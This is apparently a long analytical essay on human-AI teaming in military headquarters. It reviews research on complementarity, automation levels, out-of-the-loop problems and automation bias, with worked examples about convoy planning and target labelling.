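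Language models appear to share a fair number of their errors with people. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were correlated, quite strongly in forecasting questions and more modestly in predicting the results of social science studies. The researchers tried to reduce the correlation by instructing the model to be contrarian, to correct for human mistakes or to use different information. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task made the correlation negative.

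A person may still be a better partner for an AI than another AI is. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of people and a model were less correlated (0.41) than those of two models from different companies (0.60). The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed people and AI models did better than groups of only people or only models, because people and models made different errors, which partly cancelled out.

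For designers, this means that the most accurate machine may not be the most useful one. *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (Ryseff, 2024), an opinion piece by an analyst at the research institute RAND, gives the example of software that detects roadside bombs. Such software is easiest to train on badly hidden bombs, which soldiers can see for themselves. Ryseff wants the Pentagon to judge a detector by what it adds to the team. To illustrate with invented figures that leave out false alarms, suppose that soldiers find 60 of every 100 bombs. A detector that finds 70, including 55 that the soldiers also find, raises the team's total to 75. One that finds only 30, all of which the soldiers would miss, raises it to 90.

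### What a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the most thorough test of whether real teams meet these conditions. It reviews experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that scored people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, describing 106 experiments. These yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several conditions or measures.

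Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores, allows comparison of tasks as different as reading X-rays and writing text. On this measure, the teams beat the people alone by an average of 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). So AI usually augmented people but did not usually produce synergy.

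The results behind that average varied widely, and two factors explained part of the variation. One was the type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams scored 0.27 below the better member. In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, they scored 0.19 above it. The gain in creation tasks rests on only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often requires both an idea, which a person may supply, and a lot of routine detail, which AI fills in well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

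The other factor, which had a larger effect, was whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the team outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, the team fell short of the AI by 0.54.

One set of experiments in their sample shows this especially well, because the design, the participant pool and the AI's accuracy stayed the same while the task changed:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
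|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the hotel reviews, people using AI did much better than people alone, but they got four fewer answers right in every hundred than the AI did by itself. With the birds, people corrected the AI's wrong answers more often than they spoiled its right ones, by a margin of 17 in every hundred answers. The AI made only 27 errors in a hundred, so people must have corrected at least 63% of them. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. People could barely tell fake reviews from real ones, so they had little basis for judging when the AI was wrong about a review.

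In more than 95% of the systems in the sample, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so a different arrangement might still succeed when the AI is better than the person. Only three experiments assigned parts of the task to people and AI in advance. Their results were positive on average, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

The experiments are also old by the standards of the field. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on how people supervise AI, points out that the average loss disappeared when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023. This gave some reason to hope that newer systems would make better partners.

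*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) has since tested that hope on generative AI, which produces text and images. AI agents searched the literature, read the papers and extracted the numbers. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Teams beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better member by 0.35, a larger loss than before. Without the most unusual experiments, the shortfall drops to 0.20, so it is safer to conclude that the shortfall persists than that it has grown.

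Only 171 of the effect sizes come from experiments that tested the AI alone, and these may not be typical. The three researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work, which they call a sanity check. Like the earlier analysis, this one found larger gains over people alone where the AI was the stronger partner. Teams in which people and AI handled different parts of the task also came closer to synergy. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so the result justifies further tests but does not yet establish a design rule.

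### Stronger models and conversation

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors gained little from working with an AI that far outperformed them. The doctors scored 74% on diagnostic reasoning without help and 76% with the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), software chose between the model's answer and the people's based on how confident each was, so nobody had to be persuaded to change their mind. The model, GPT-5-mini, scored 68.9%, and the majority vote of online participants scored 49.9%. The best combination reached 69.3%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance in this study. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

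Shi and colleagues chose tasks on which models still make many mistakes, such as spotting deception or unsafe actions by another AI. Votes by three people were right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right 65.3% of the time. Choosing the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 78.0%, so a team could have done much better than either alone. But showing people three candidate answers from the model, each with reasons, did not help overall. Their accuracy rose by 7.3 points on the questions Sonnet got right but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on those it got wrong.

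Assistance reduced both *o* and *r* in the inequality. People spoiled fewer of the model's correct answers but also repaired far fewer of its errors, so their overall score hardly changed, at 61.7%. The comparison is slightly unfair to the team, because on two of the eight sets of questions Sonnet could search the web when it worked alone but not when it assisted people. Even so, the drop in repairs matters to anyone who wants an officer to act as a check on an AI, because a staff can become more accurate with an AI's help while catching fewer of its mistakes.

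*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It analyses how 667 people answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, got 71% alone, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B got 39%. After adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The teams with GPT-4o also beat GPT-4o alone. People improved even on questions that the model could not solve alone, so they can't simply have been copying its answers.

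They ran the same analysis on an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and an explanation but could not reply. The gains in that experiment came almost entirely from accepting correct advice. On every question the AI got wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people who didn't. Conversation may explain the difference between the experiments, because someone who can ask a model to check a step has a chance to expose its error. But the two experiments also used different people, questions and AI systems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of conversation.

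A more accurate model is also harder for a team to beat. To beat GPT-4o's 71% accuracy, people had to be about two and a half times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. With a current model that gets nearly all such questions right, that ratio would have to be much higher, whether or not people can talk to the model.

People can still improve on a capable model's results when they know things it doesn't, or judge its proposals well. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) reports an experiment in which people decided how much stock to order. Everyone had the output of a conventional planning algorithm. People who also saw a language model's proposals scored about 10% higher than the better of two alternatives: people with the algorithm alone, and the model with the algorithm alone. The result covers only three simulated supply problems, but ordering stock is closer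 to a brigade logistics officer's work than a physics exam is.

### When AI holds a post of its own

The inequality describes teams in which a person reviews a machine's work. In other teams the AI does its own part of the job, as a staff officer does, and no one checks every decision it makes.

*Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) tested such teams in NeoCITIES, a simulation of emergency response in a fictional city. The three members of each team control the police, the fire service and the hazardous-materials unit. A tanker collision, for instance, needs a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck, and some incidents need their vehicles in a particular order. Teams score points for sending the right vehicles quickly.

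The researchers compared four kinds of three-member team, with ten teams of each kind: three people, two people and one AI, one person and two AIs, and three AIs. The 60 human players were online workers who played five rounds of five minutes each. The AI had learned the game over 200,000 practice rounds by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error that rewards success. People could send each other messages, but the AI could neither read nor write them.

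Mixed teams scored about 17% less than the all-AI teams and roughly twice as much as the all-human ones. In the terms used here, adding an AI augmented the people but produced no synergy. Mixed teams with one AI scored almost the same as those with two. This may be because a single slow member can delay the response to an incident that needs several vehicles, so replacing one of two people with an AI does not remove the delay.

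People in the all-human teams, which performed worst, rated their shared understanding at about 75 out of 100, compared with about 43 in both kinds of mixed team. A staff's sense of how well it works with an AI is therefore weak evidence of how well it performs.

The simulation suited the AI unusually well. The AI received the position of every vehicle and incident as data, the rules never changed, and its training rewarded it for getting vehicles closer to the incidents that needed them. The people were beginners. A headquarters has no complete map of the enemy and cannot rehearse the same battle 200,000 times. Still, the experiment shows that people add little to a team when the task is fast, fully visible and easy to score. Parts of staff work, such as assigning trucks to roads, are close to this kind of task, but choosing where to cross a defended river is not.

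### From the laboratory to a headquarters

Most of this evidence comes from online workers, students and doctors answering questions with known answers. A staff choosing among three courses of action never learns how the other two would have turned out, and even a successful plan may have been lucky. Nobody can calculate *p*, *r* or *o* for such a choice as they can for a set of knee scans. Air Force trials of AI planning aids come closer to staff work, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good plan.

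Results also depend on who is on the team. Xu and colleagues warn that experts might produce quite different results from their lay participants, and Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that online workers gained less from generative AI than other people did. Officers know things about their units and the ground that online workers don't, which should help them correct errors. But officers also have less time to check each answer, and more people are involved, so an error that the intelligence officer catches can remain in the version of the plan that the logistics officer is using.

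Staff work also includes both kinds of task that Vaccaro and colleagues separated. Drafting an order is a creation task, and comparing plans is a decision task. Their results give more reason to expect people and AI to work well together in drafting orders than in comparing plans, though the gains in creation tasks were uncertain.

The assumption that all errors cost the same fails badly in war. If repairing an error saves an average cost of *V* and spoiling a correct answer adds an average cost of *C*, review is worthwhile when

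(1 − *p*)*oV* > *prC*

Suppose an AI is right about 90% of the routes it checks for mines, and human reviewers correct 30% of its errors but spoil 5% of its correct answers. In 100 routes, they correct 3 answers and spoil 4.5, which lowers the team's accuracy to 88.5%. Review is still well worth having if the reviewers mostly correct cases where the AI called a mined road safe and mostly err by closing safe roads, because each correction may save lives while each new error adds an hour's detour. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about rare but very serious errors in medicine and the courts.

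An AI's accuracy can also fall without warning, because an enemy has a strong incentive to reduce it. Suppose reviewers repair 30% of an AI's errors. If the AI is 90% accurate, they improve on it only if they spoil less than about 3.3% of its correct answers. If decoys and jamming cut its accuracy to 60%, that limit rises to 20%. Reviewers who seemed to lower accuracy in peacetime tests may then be badly needed. But the same decoys may also fool the reviewers, who can't repair errors they share with the AI.

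A staff can at least measure the parts of its work that have right answers. In an exercise, umpires know how many vehicles are behind the hill and how long a convoy took to reach the bridge. If officers write down their own estimate before they see the AI's, and the staff records both along with the final figure, it can count the wrong answers that were corrected and the right answers that were changed to wrong ones, as the researchers who studied clinicians did. The 101st Airborne officers who caught wrong travel times in their AI's output had counted some of the corrections. To learn whether their review made the plan more accurate, they would also have needed to count the correct times that somebody changed.

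## Does more automation improve or degrade joint performance?

When an AI takes over more of a staff's work, the staff may correct fewer of its errors. A logistics officer who built the convoy timetable by hand will quickly see that a new version sends fuel trucks down a road that closed yesterday, but one who has spent the past week only approving timetables may not know the road exists. However, the automated timetable is ready hours earlier and is usually right.

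Researchers have studied this question for more than forty years, mostly with students, pilots and plant operators at simulators. In laboratory experiments, more automation generally improves results while the automation works and worsens them when it fails. Researchers still disagree about whether failures harm the performance of experienced professionals to the same extent.

### What automation leaves for people

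In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers put computers in control of plants because they regard human operators as unreliable, but still leave operators the tasks that designers cannot automate. Those tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it goes wrong.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly and in few actions. One who has only watched a screen for a year repeatedly overshoots, and then can't tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own handling. People take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual despite being out of practice. Their knowledge fades too, since people build it by using it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge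 reported a worry that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, which later operators would lack. An army could face the same problem when the officers who learned to plan without AI retire.

A person taking over from automation also needs to know the current situation, but has no time to catch up if they must act the moment the automation fails. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

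People are bad at monitoring machines. Vigilance experiments showed that even a highly motivated person can't maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm helps, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm has stopped working. Automatic controls can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until they no longer can, so Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously.

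If engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator can't verify its decisions one by one and can only judge whether they look acceptable. An operator who reworks every decision may cancel the benefit. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with the computer's help, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. She called such work "very boring but very responsible." At one plant, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

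She concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Her paper draws on other people's studies and cases from industry rather than an experiment of its own. In a 2017 article also called *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch considered the problems still unresolved.

### How people lose the picture

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the takeover problem in 1995 and gave it its usual name, the out-of-the-loop problem. People did a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. How much control they had over the decisions varied. When the expert system failed, people with poorer situation awareness took longer to decide. They had still noticed the individual facts but understood less of what they meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was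 a shift from active to passive thinking, because following someone else's solution takes less thought than working one out.

Together with Bainbridge's observations, this suggests how a staff might go from less engagement to a failed recovery:

1. The machine takes over more of the steps, so people do less of the reasoning and get less feedback.
2. It works well, so they trust it and turn to other tasks.
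3. Their understanding of the situation falls behind events.
4. When the machine fails, they notice late or not at all.
5. They then have to rebuild the picture under time pressure, with skills they have not used for months.

Adding automation, and making it more reliable, lowers people's awareness of the situation and makes them less able to take over, a problem that Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the automation conundrum. Reliability makes the problem worse because people check a system less the longer it runs without failing.

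The second step can happen without any laziness. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) points out that automation is often meant to free people for other work. If a brigade can produce a plan with three officers instead of eight, it will soon give the other five something else to do.

### Eighteen experiments

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments to test whether this pattern holds generally. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine counted as more automated if it handled later stages of the task, handled more stages, or did more of the work within a stage. The researchers called the expected pattern the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder.

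Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and by result, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. A score of +1 means the result rose with every increase in automation, −1 means it fell with every increase, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

| Measure | Experiments | Average agreement with more automation |
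|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and, less strongly, with worse recovery. It also seemed to lower workload, though that result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Results varied a good deal between experiments. Situation awareness rose with automation in two of the eleven experiments that measured it.

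Recovery dropped most steeply once a machine went beyond analysing information and began to choose or carry out actions. In the six experiments that compared machines on either side of this line, the score for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is the most quoted number in the literature, but it is based on very little data, because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues explain the drop with a finding from memory research, that people remember what they have produced themselves better than what they have only read. An officer who has to choose the crossing site must go through the evidence for each one.

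Each step up in automation seemed to bring both benefits and drawbacks, so the analysis doesn't support the popular compromise of a medium level that captures only the benefits. Rankings also can't show how much worse a recovery gets, which a designer has to know. Suppose a tool that maps the enemy could also pick the brigade's route. Picking the route saves ten minutes per plan when it works and loses five hours when it fails, because the officers first have to work out what the tool has done. The extra step saves time overall if it fails on fewer than 1 plan in 31. Making the tool more reliable may not settle the matter, because the conundrum implies that staff are less prepared for rarer failures and so lose more time on each one. If each failure loses ten hours, the limit moves to 1 in 61.

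### Facts or recommendations

Two experiments on military tasks more closely resemble work in a headquarters. They tested aids that gave wrong answers instead of breaking down, and a planning AI is more likely to fail by giving wrong answers. Onnasch and colleagues included both experiments in their figure for routine performance but not in their figure for breakdowns, so the experiments are separate evidence about the line between analysing and choosing.

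Crocoll and Coury (1990) trained people to identify aircraft and then gave them a computer aid. One group saw the aircraft's status, another saw a recommended action, and a third saw both. A correct aid helped all three groups. When the aid was wrong, it did the least harm to those who saw only the status, presumably because they still had to make the decision themselves and could notice that something didn't fit.

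Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a targeting task that resembles a staff's fire-support work. Their 18 participants had to decide quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy. One automated aid only organised the relevant information. Three others supported the decision itself, with displays that ranged from a list of possible pairings to a single recommendation. Each aid was right either 80% or 60% of the time.

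People were faster when the aid was correct. When aids were 80% reliable, wrong decision support reduced accuracy more than wrong information did. When aids were 60% reliable, wrong answers of both kinds reduced accuracy. Limiting the aid to information therefore protected people only when the aid was fairly reliable. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee reliable recommendations to let users inspect the raw data.

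In a third experiment, reported in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), pilots in a simulator either did everything by hand, let the computer find and identify the target but controlled weapon release themselves, or left the whole sequence to the computer. They tracked least accurately when they did everything by hand. On a monitoring task, they responded faster when they controlled the release than under full automation. The paper recommends leaving the release to the pilot because of these results, whereas most arguments for human control over weapons are ethical or legal.

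Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested thirty people on a simulated control task in which the machine took over different parts of the work and sometimes failed. Automating the execution of actions helped most in normal operation but also harmed recovery from failures the most. Letting the computer select among options improved situation awareness, which is evidence against the idea that choosing is always the wrong thing to automate. When people and the computer generated options jointly, they did worse than when either generated them alone. This result is relevant to staffs that want to develop courses of action with an AI, although the 1999 software could not explain or discuss an option.

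### Four drones and one operator

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), by Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues working with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, is the best recent test of levels of automation in a military setting. The 41 participants in the analysis each supervised four simulated drones that scouted routes for a supply convoy. The drones photographed soldiers, who then had to be labeled as friendly, enemy or neutral. At the end of each mission, the participant picked the route that was free of enemies. Each participant flew four five-minute missions, one at each level of automation.

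The drones found about 92% of the targets, missing two per mission. In the three automated conditions, they also labelled the targets and got about 92% of the labels right, with two errors per mission.

| Condition | Who labels a target | Targets correct | Workload (0–100) | Wrong route chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The person | 84.3% | 61 | 4 of 41 |
| Advice | The person, after a suggestion | 85.0% | 61 | 0 of 41 |
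| Consent | The drone, if the person confirms | 89.1% | 54 | 1 of 41 |
| Veto | The drone, unless the person changes it | 88.5% | 53 | 2 of 41 |

The consent and veto modes produced clearly better scores than the manual and advice modes, with less stress and workload. Consent and veto did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The drones alone would have labelled about 85% of the targets correctly, so the people who could confirm or overrule them probably did slightly better with the drones than either would have done alone.

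However, as automation increased, more participants failed to correct the drones' wrong labels, and these failures were most common under veto. People also found fewer of the missed targets under veto than in any other condition, including manual, although they had the most time to look and several had said that this mode left them free to scan the camera feeds. Overall scores were almost the same under consent and veto, so a commander who looked only at those scores would not see that people were catching fewer mistakes under veto.

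Rebensky and colleagues recommend consent for this kind of task. They also argue that advice and consent led to the best route decisions, but a difference between zero and four wrong choices among 41 people could easily be due to chance. The participants were 24 years old on average, and more than half had never flown a drone. The researchers told them that the drones made mistakes about one time in ten, a warning that operators would not get in combat. They also excluded six people whose trust, or whose habit of taking their own photographs, was far from the average. These exclusions matter because the study is about how people rely on machines.

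Advice and consent are one step apart on the ten-level scale. In both conditions, the drone offered the same label with the same accuracy, and a person had to approve it. Under advice, the person picked the label from a menu, and the drone reported what it "thinks" a target is. Under consent, the menu was already set to the drone's answer, and the drone reported how it had "marked" the target. The score was four points higher under consent and the workload seven points lower, largely because of these differences in the menu and wording. Many participants said they second-guessed themselves when a drone made a wrong suggestion.

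### Do professionals fall as hard?

A student's performance on a drone simulator after ten minutes of training may tell us little about how a major with fifteen years of service would perform. Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, have made this objection most forcefully. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that 14 of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used only students.

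The four studies with professionals hardly fit the general pattern. More automation clearly helped the airline pilots in one study, but they also did worse when the aid failed, so Onnasch and colleagues cite it as support for the trade-off. Automation had no effect on any measure for air traffic controllers or for military personnel who scheduled several drones. In the fourth study, Air Force personnel planning drone routes did worse in routine performance as automation increased. These studies therefore cast doubt on the benefits of automation as well as on its costs.

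Jamieson and Skraaning then published an experiment with licensed nuclear crews, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). The crews worked through realistic procedures in a full control-room simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system. Their situation awareness rose with automation, contrary to the prediction that it would fall. Their workload and their performance when something failed did not change measurably.

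Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), where DOA stands for degree of automation. Their main objection is that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed, and the procedure system kept working and helped the crews deal with it, so one would expect more support to be useful. Similarly, if a bridge collapses while a military staff's planning software works perfectly, the staff's response does not show how they would handle a bad plan from the software.

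They also questioned the measure of awareness. The crews rated how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. With only eight crews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a real effect on recovery. It also did not measure routine performance, so it could not have shown a trade-off between routine performance and performance during a failure.

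Another objection is that the crews themselves reported more out-of-the-loop trouble as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list these ratings as support for the lumberjack model and defend the awareness measure, which had picked up differences between scenarios. But Jamieson and Skraaning gave the ratings little weight because performance had not changed, which seems too dismissive. Experienced operators may sense a loss of control before it shows in a short test, though they may also simply dislike the new system.

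The slides describe an earlier study that tested heavy automation more directly. A computer took a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power while operators watched and stepped in when equipment failed. The researchers searched the records for signs that operators had lost track of what was happening, and found 17 probable cases and 127 in which they had not. After plant experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. In *Impact of Automation*, Nora Balfe tested experienced railway signallers at three levels of automation. Their workload fell as automation increased, even when disruption upset the timetable. In both studies, the problems arose in the equipment or the trains rather than in the automation.

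Wickens and colleagues are right that these studies do not refute the lumberjack effect, but they concede that nobody has shown that it holds in complex work. In 2024, Skraaning and Jamieson weakened the objection about the valve by pointing out that automation often fails because of what surrounds it. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that then worked as programmed. A planning tool that classifies a decoy as a tank battalion would fail in the same way. None of the studies of professionals described here has properly tested this kind of failure.

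The nuclear results also depend on conditions that a headquarters seldom has. Licensed operators train for years on one plant and know its behaviour thoroughly, whereas staff officers change posts every few years and their software may change every few months. Most laboratory experiments make the automation fail several times in an hour, and people catch later failures better than the first. An officer may see only one serious failure in a whole campaign, so these experiments could understate the danger.

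### Are levels worth having?

Part of this argument is about the ten-level scale and its successors. Critics question why anyone should design with such a scale if it can't predict how well people will perform.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can assign a level of automation to realistic work. They revisited a 1998 nuclear simulator study in which experts had rated six scenarios as high or low in automation, and tried to reproduce those ratings by counting what the automatic devices did and for how long. They could get almost any rating, depending on how they counted.

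Practitioners have had similar trouble applying levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation report on several airlines that wrote explicit levels into their policies, then dropped them after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not fit a ranked scale. At a 2014 workshop for petroleum engineers, a speaker from the oilfield company Schlumberger asked whether anyone had found the levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody had.

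Other researchers object to levels of automation for different reasons. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods*, sorted the proposals from a journal issue on the subject. Missy Cummings saw no use for the levels except to classify systems. Neelam Naikar argued that the levels describe who does a task, whereas a team that has to adapt needs to know who could do it. Catherine Burns thought the approach might be too slow for how quickly companies now develop systems.

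Kaber and Endsley defend the scales. They argue that "semi-autonomous" can mean almost anything, whereas a designer who uses levels has to specify who controls what. Levels also let researchers measure the effects on awareness, workload and performance, they say, and a system can still change its level during a task. The National Academies committee, which Endsley chaired, declared the criticisms refuted. "Refuted" is too strong, because the airlines' experience gives the criticisms some support.

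Kaber suggests that designers could use levels of automation early, to sketch possible divisions of work, and then turn to other methods for the details, such as the coactive design that Johnson and colleagues developed. The drone experiment supports this, because a scale can record that a person must approve each label but not that a preset menu made approval quick.

### Which stages to automate

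The committee drew a fairly clear practical lesson from the research, which is that AI will be most useful, and least likely to leave people out of the loop, when it helps them understand a situation, especially by combining large amounts of data from different sources. At the bridge, such software would merge drone footage, radio intercepts and patrol reports into one map of the enemy.

AI that recommends decisions can also help if it presents its reasons in a way people easily understand. Even then, its recommendations can bias the people who read them, which the committee treats as a separate problem. AI that carries out instructions reduces some work, but people then have to check that it followed them properly. Giving AI a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it, is the riskiest arrangement because people then know least about what is happening and suffer most when the AI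 is wrong.

The committee doubted that intermediate levels of automation would solve the problem, because they improved people's awareness compared with full automation, but generally not by enough. It did not propose banning high levels, since in settings such as cyber defence an attack may unfold too fast for anyone to approve each response. People then supervise from outside the decision loop, and designers should assume that they will be looking elsewhere. The usual remedy is to make the system more transparent, but that helps only once somebody is looking at it, so the system also needs to alert people to events it can't handle. The committee knew of no good way to do this, or to help people rebuild their understanding quickly.

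It also raised a problem that the experiments barely address. A headquarters may run several AI systems at once, with different levels of automation. If one sorts intelligence reports, another recommends targets and a third reroutes convoys automatically, the officer has to remember which of them needs a response. An error in the first can pass through the other two before anyone notices it.

These recommendations sensibly favour AI in the early steps of planning and caution in the later ones, but the evidence for a sharp line between the two is weaker than its influence suggests. It rests on a figure of −0.90 from two experiments and a handful of aids that gave bad advice, and it has not been clearly confirmed among professionals. The case for keeping people involved in choices is stronger where failures have serious consequences and a person would really have to take over. If a wrong answer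 does little harm and is easy to spot, as with the format of an order, a staff can automate the whole job.

### When the machine learns and talks

Most of this research used automation that followed fixed rules. Endsley's *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI and adds five of its own. One, that AI is still not very intelligent, quickly became dated. The other four concern people's understanding of AI, and most of the problems they describe get worse as AI improves. Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, explains all five to its industry in *Five AI paradoxes*.

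An AI that learns and adapts is harder to understand, and a more capable one leaves people less practised at compensating for its weaknesses. Its limits and biases are also harder to see, so people find it harder to decide when to use it. The more naturally it communicates, the less people can tell from its manner whether to trust it. Given bad data, a language model can argue well for a plausible but wrong road, which is harder to notice than the route through a lake that an old planning program might produce.

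Bainbridge wanted automation to fail obviously, but language models usually fail without visible signs. The officer may never take over, because nothing appears to have stopped working. In a 2026 experiment by Shi and colleagues, people who saw a model's candidate answers became worse at the questions the model got wrong. This resembles the lumberjack effect, but without a breakdown.

Automation can slow people down as well as make them less accurate. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2025) connects the older research to studies of people who use AI to write and program. Some of these studies found that AI made people more productive, but many found that it made them less productive. The paper gives several reasons for the losses, including that people switch from producing work to evaluating it, that the tools interrupt them, and that automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder.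 For example, a staff officer might get a draft in thirty seconds, then spend forty minutes finding the two wrong travel times in it.

Research on cars suggests some caution about any general law. Partly automated driving leaves the driver responsible for watching the road, much as Bainbridge's operator had to watch the plant. Yet Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe the earlier findings as mixed. Some studies reported that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, while others did not. Some found harmful effects on mental workload, and others found workload about the same as in manual driving.

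In a headquarters, language models also blur the distinction between information and recommendations, on which the National Academies' advice depends. In the experiments that favoured information, the aid reported a status or organised a few facts, and people still had to choose. A model that reduces two hundred intelligence reports to one page is formally only analysing information, but it also selects what the officers see, and they can't tell from the page what it left out. If the page omits the only patrol report of engineers under the bridge, the staff may choose the wrong plan even with full authority and close attention. Linking each sentence to its source helps them check what the page contains, but somebody still has to read at least a sample of the original reports to find what is missing.

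## Why do people follow bad advice and reject good advice, and what helps?

An officer may never open the two hundred patrol reports behind an AI's one-page summary, because the summary reads well and the earlier ones have been right all week. This is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. A colleague who caught the same AI in a silly mistake on Monday may ignore its correct warning on Thursday. This is unwarranted rejection, which researchers often call algorithm aversion.

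Automation bias produces errors of commission, when people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Rejecting good advice gets less attention but can be just as deadly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. According to the paper, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

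### When following is the right choice

A person can judge well and still follow wrong advice. Suppose an officer thinks the vehicles across the river are trucks and, when this confident, is right about 70% of the time. An AI that is right 80% of the time labels them as rocket launchers. If the vehicles must be one or the other, both were equally likely beforehand, and the officer's errors are unrelated to the AI's, then the AI is right and the officer wrong in 0.8 × 0.3 = 24% of such cases. The officer is right and the AI wrong in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right 63% of the time (24 out of 38), so the officer should follow it, even though it will be wrong more than a third of the time. An officer who is right 90% of the time should keep the original answer.

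In this simple case, the rule is to side with whoever is more reliable on the question at hand. To rely on the AI appropriately, people therefore have to judge both how good it is at this kind of case and how good they are themselves, and they often get both wrong. Researchers call judging the AI accurately "trust calibration."

As the automation conundrum implies, reliability makes people less careful. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, cite evidence that seeing one failure can make people distrust a system, even if it is normally very reliable. They also cite a study by Chong and colleagues in which people blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes, lost confidence, and then relied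 even more on the poorly performing AI.

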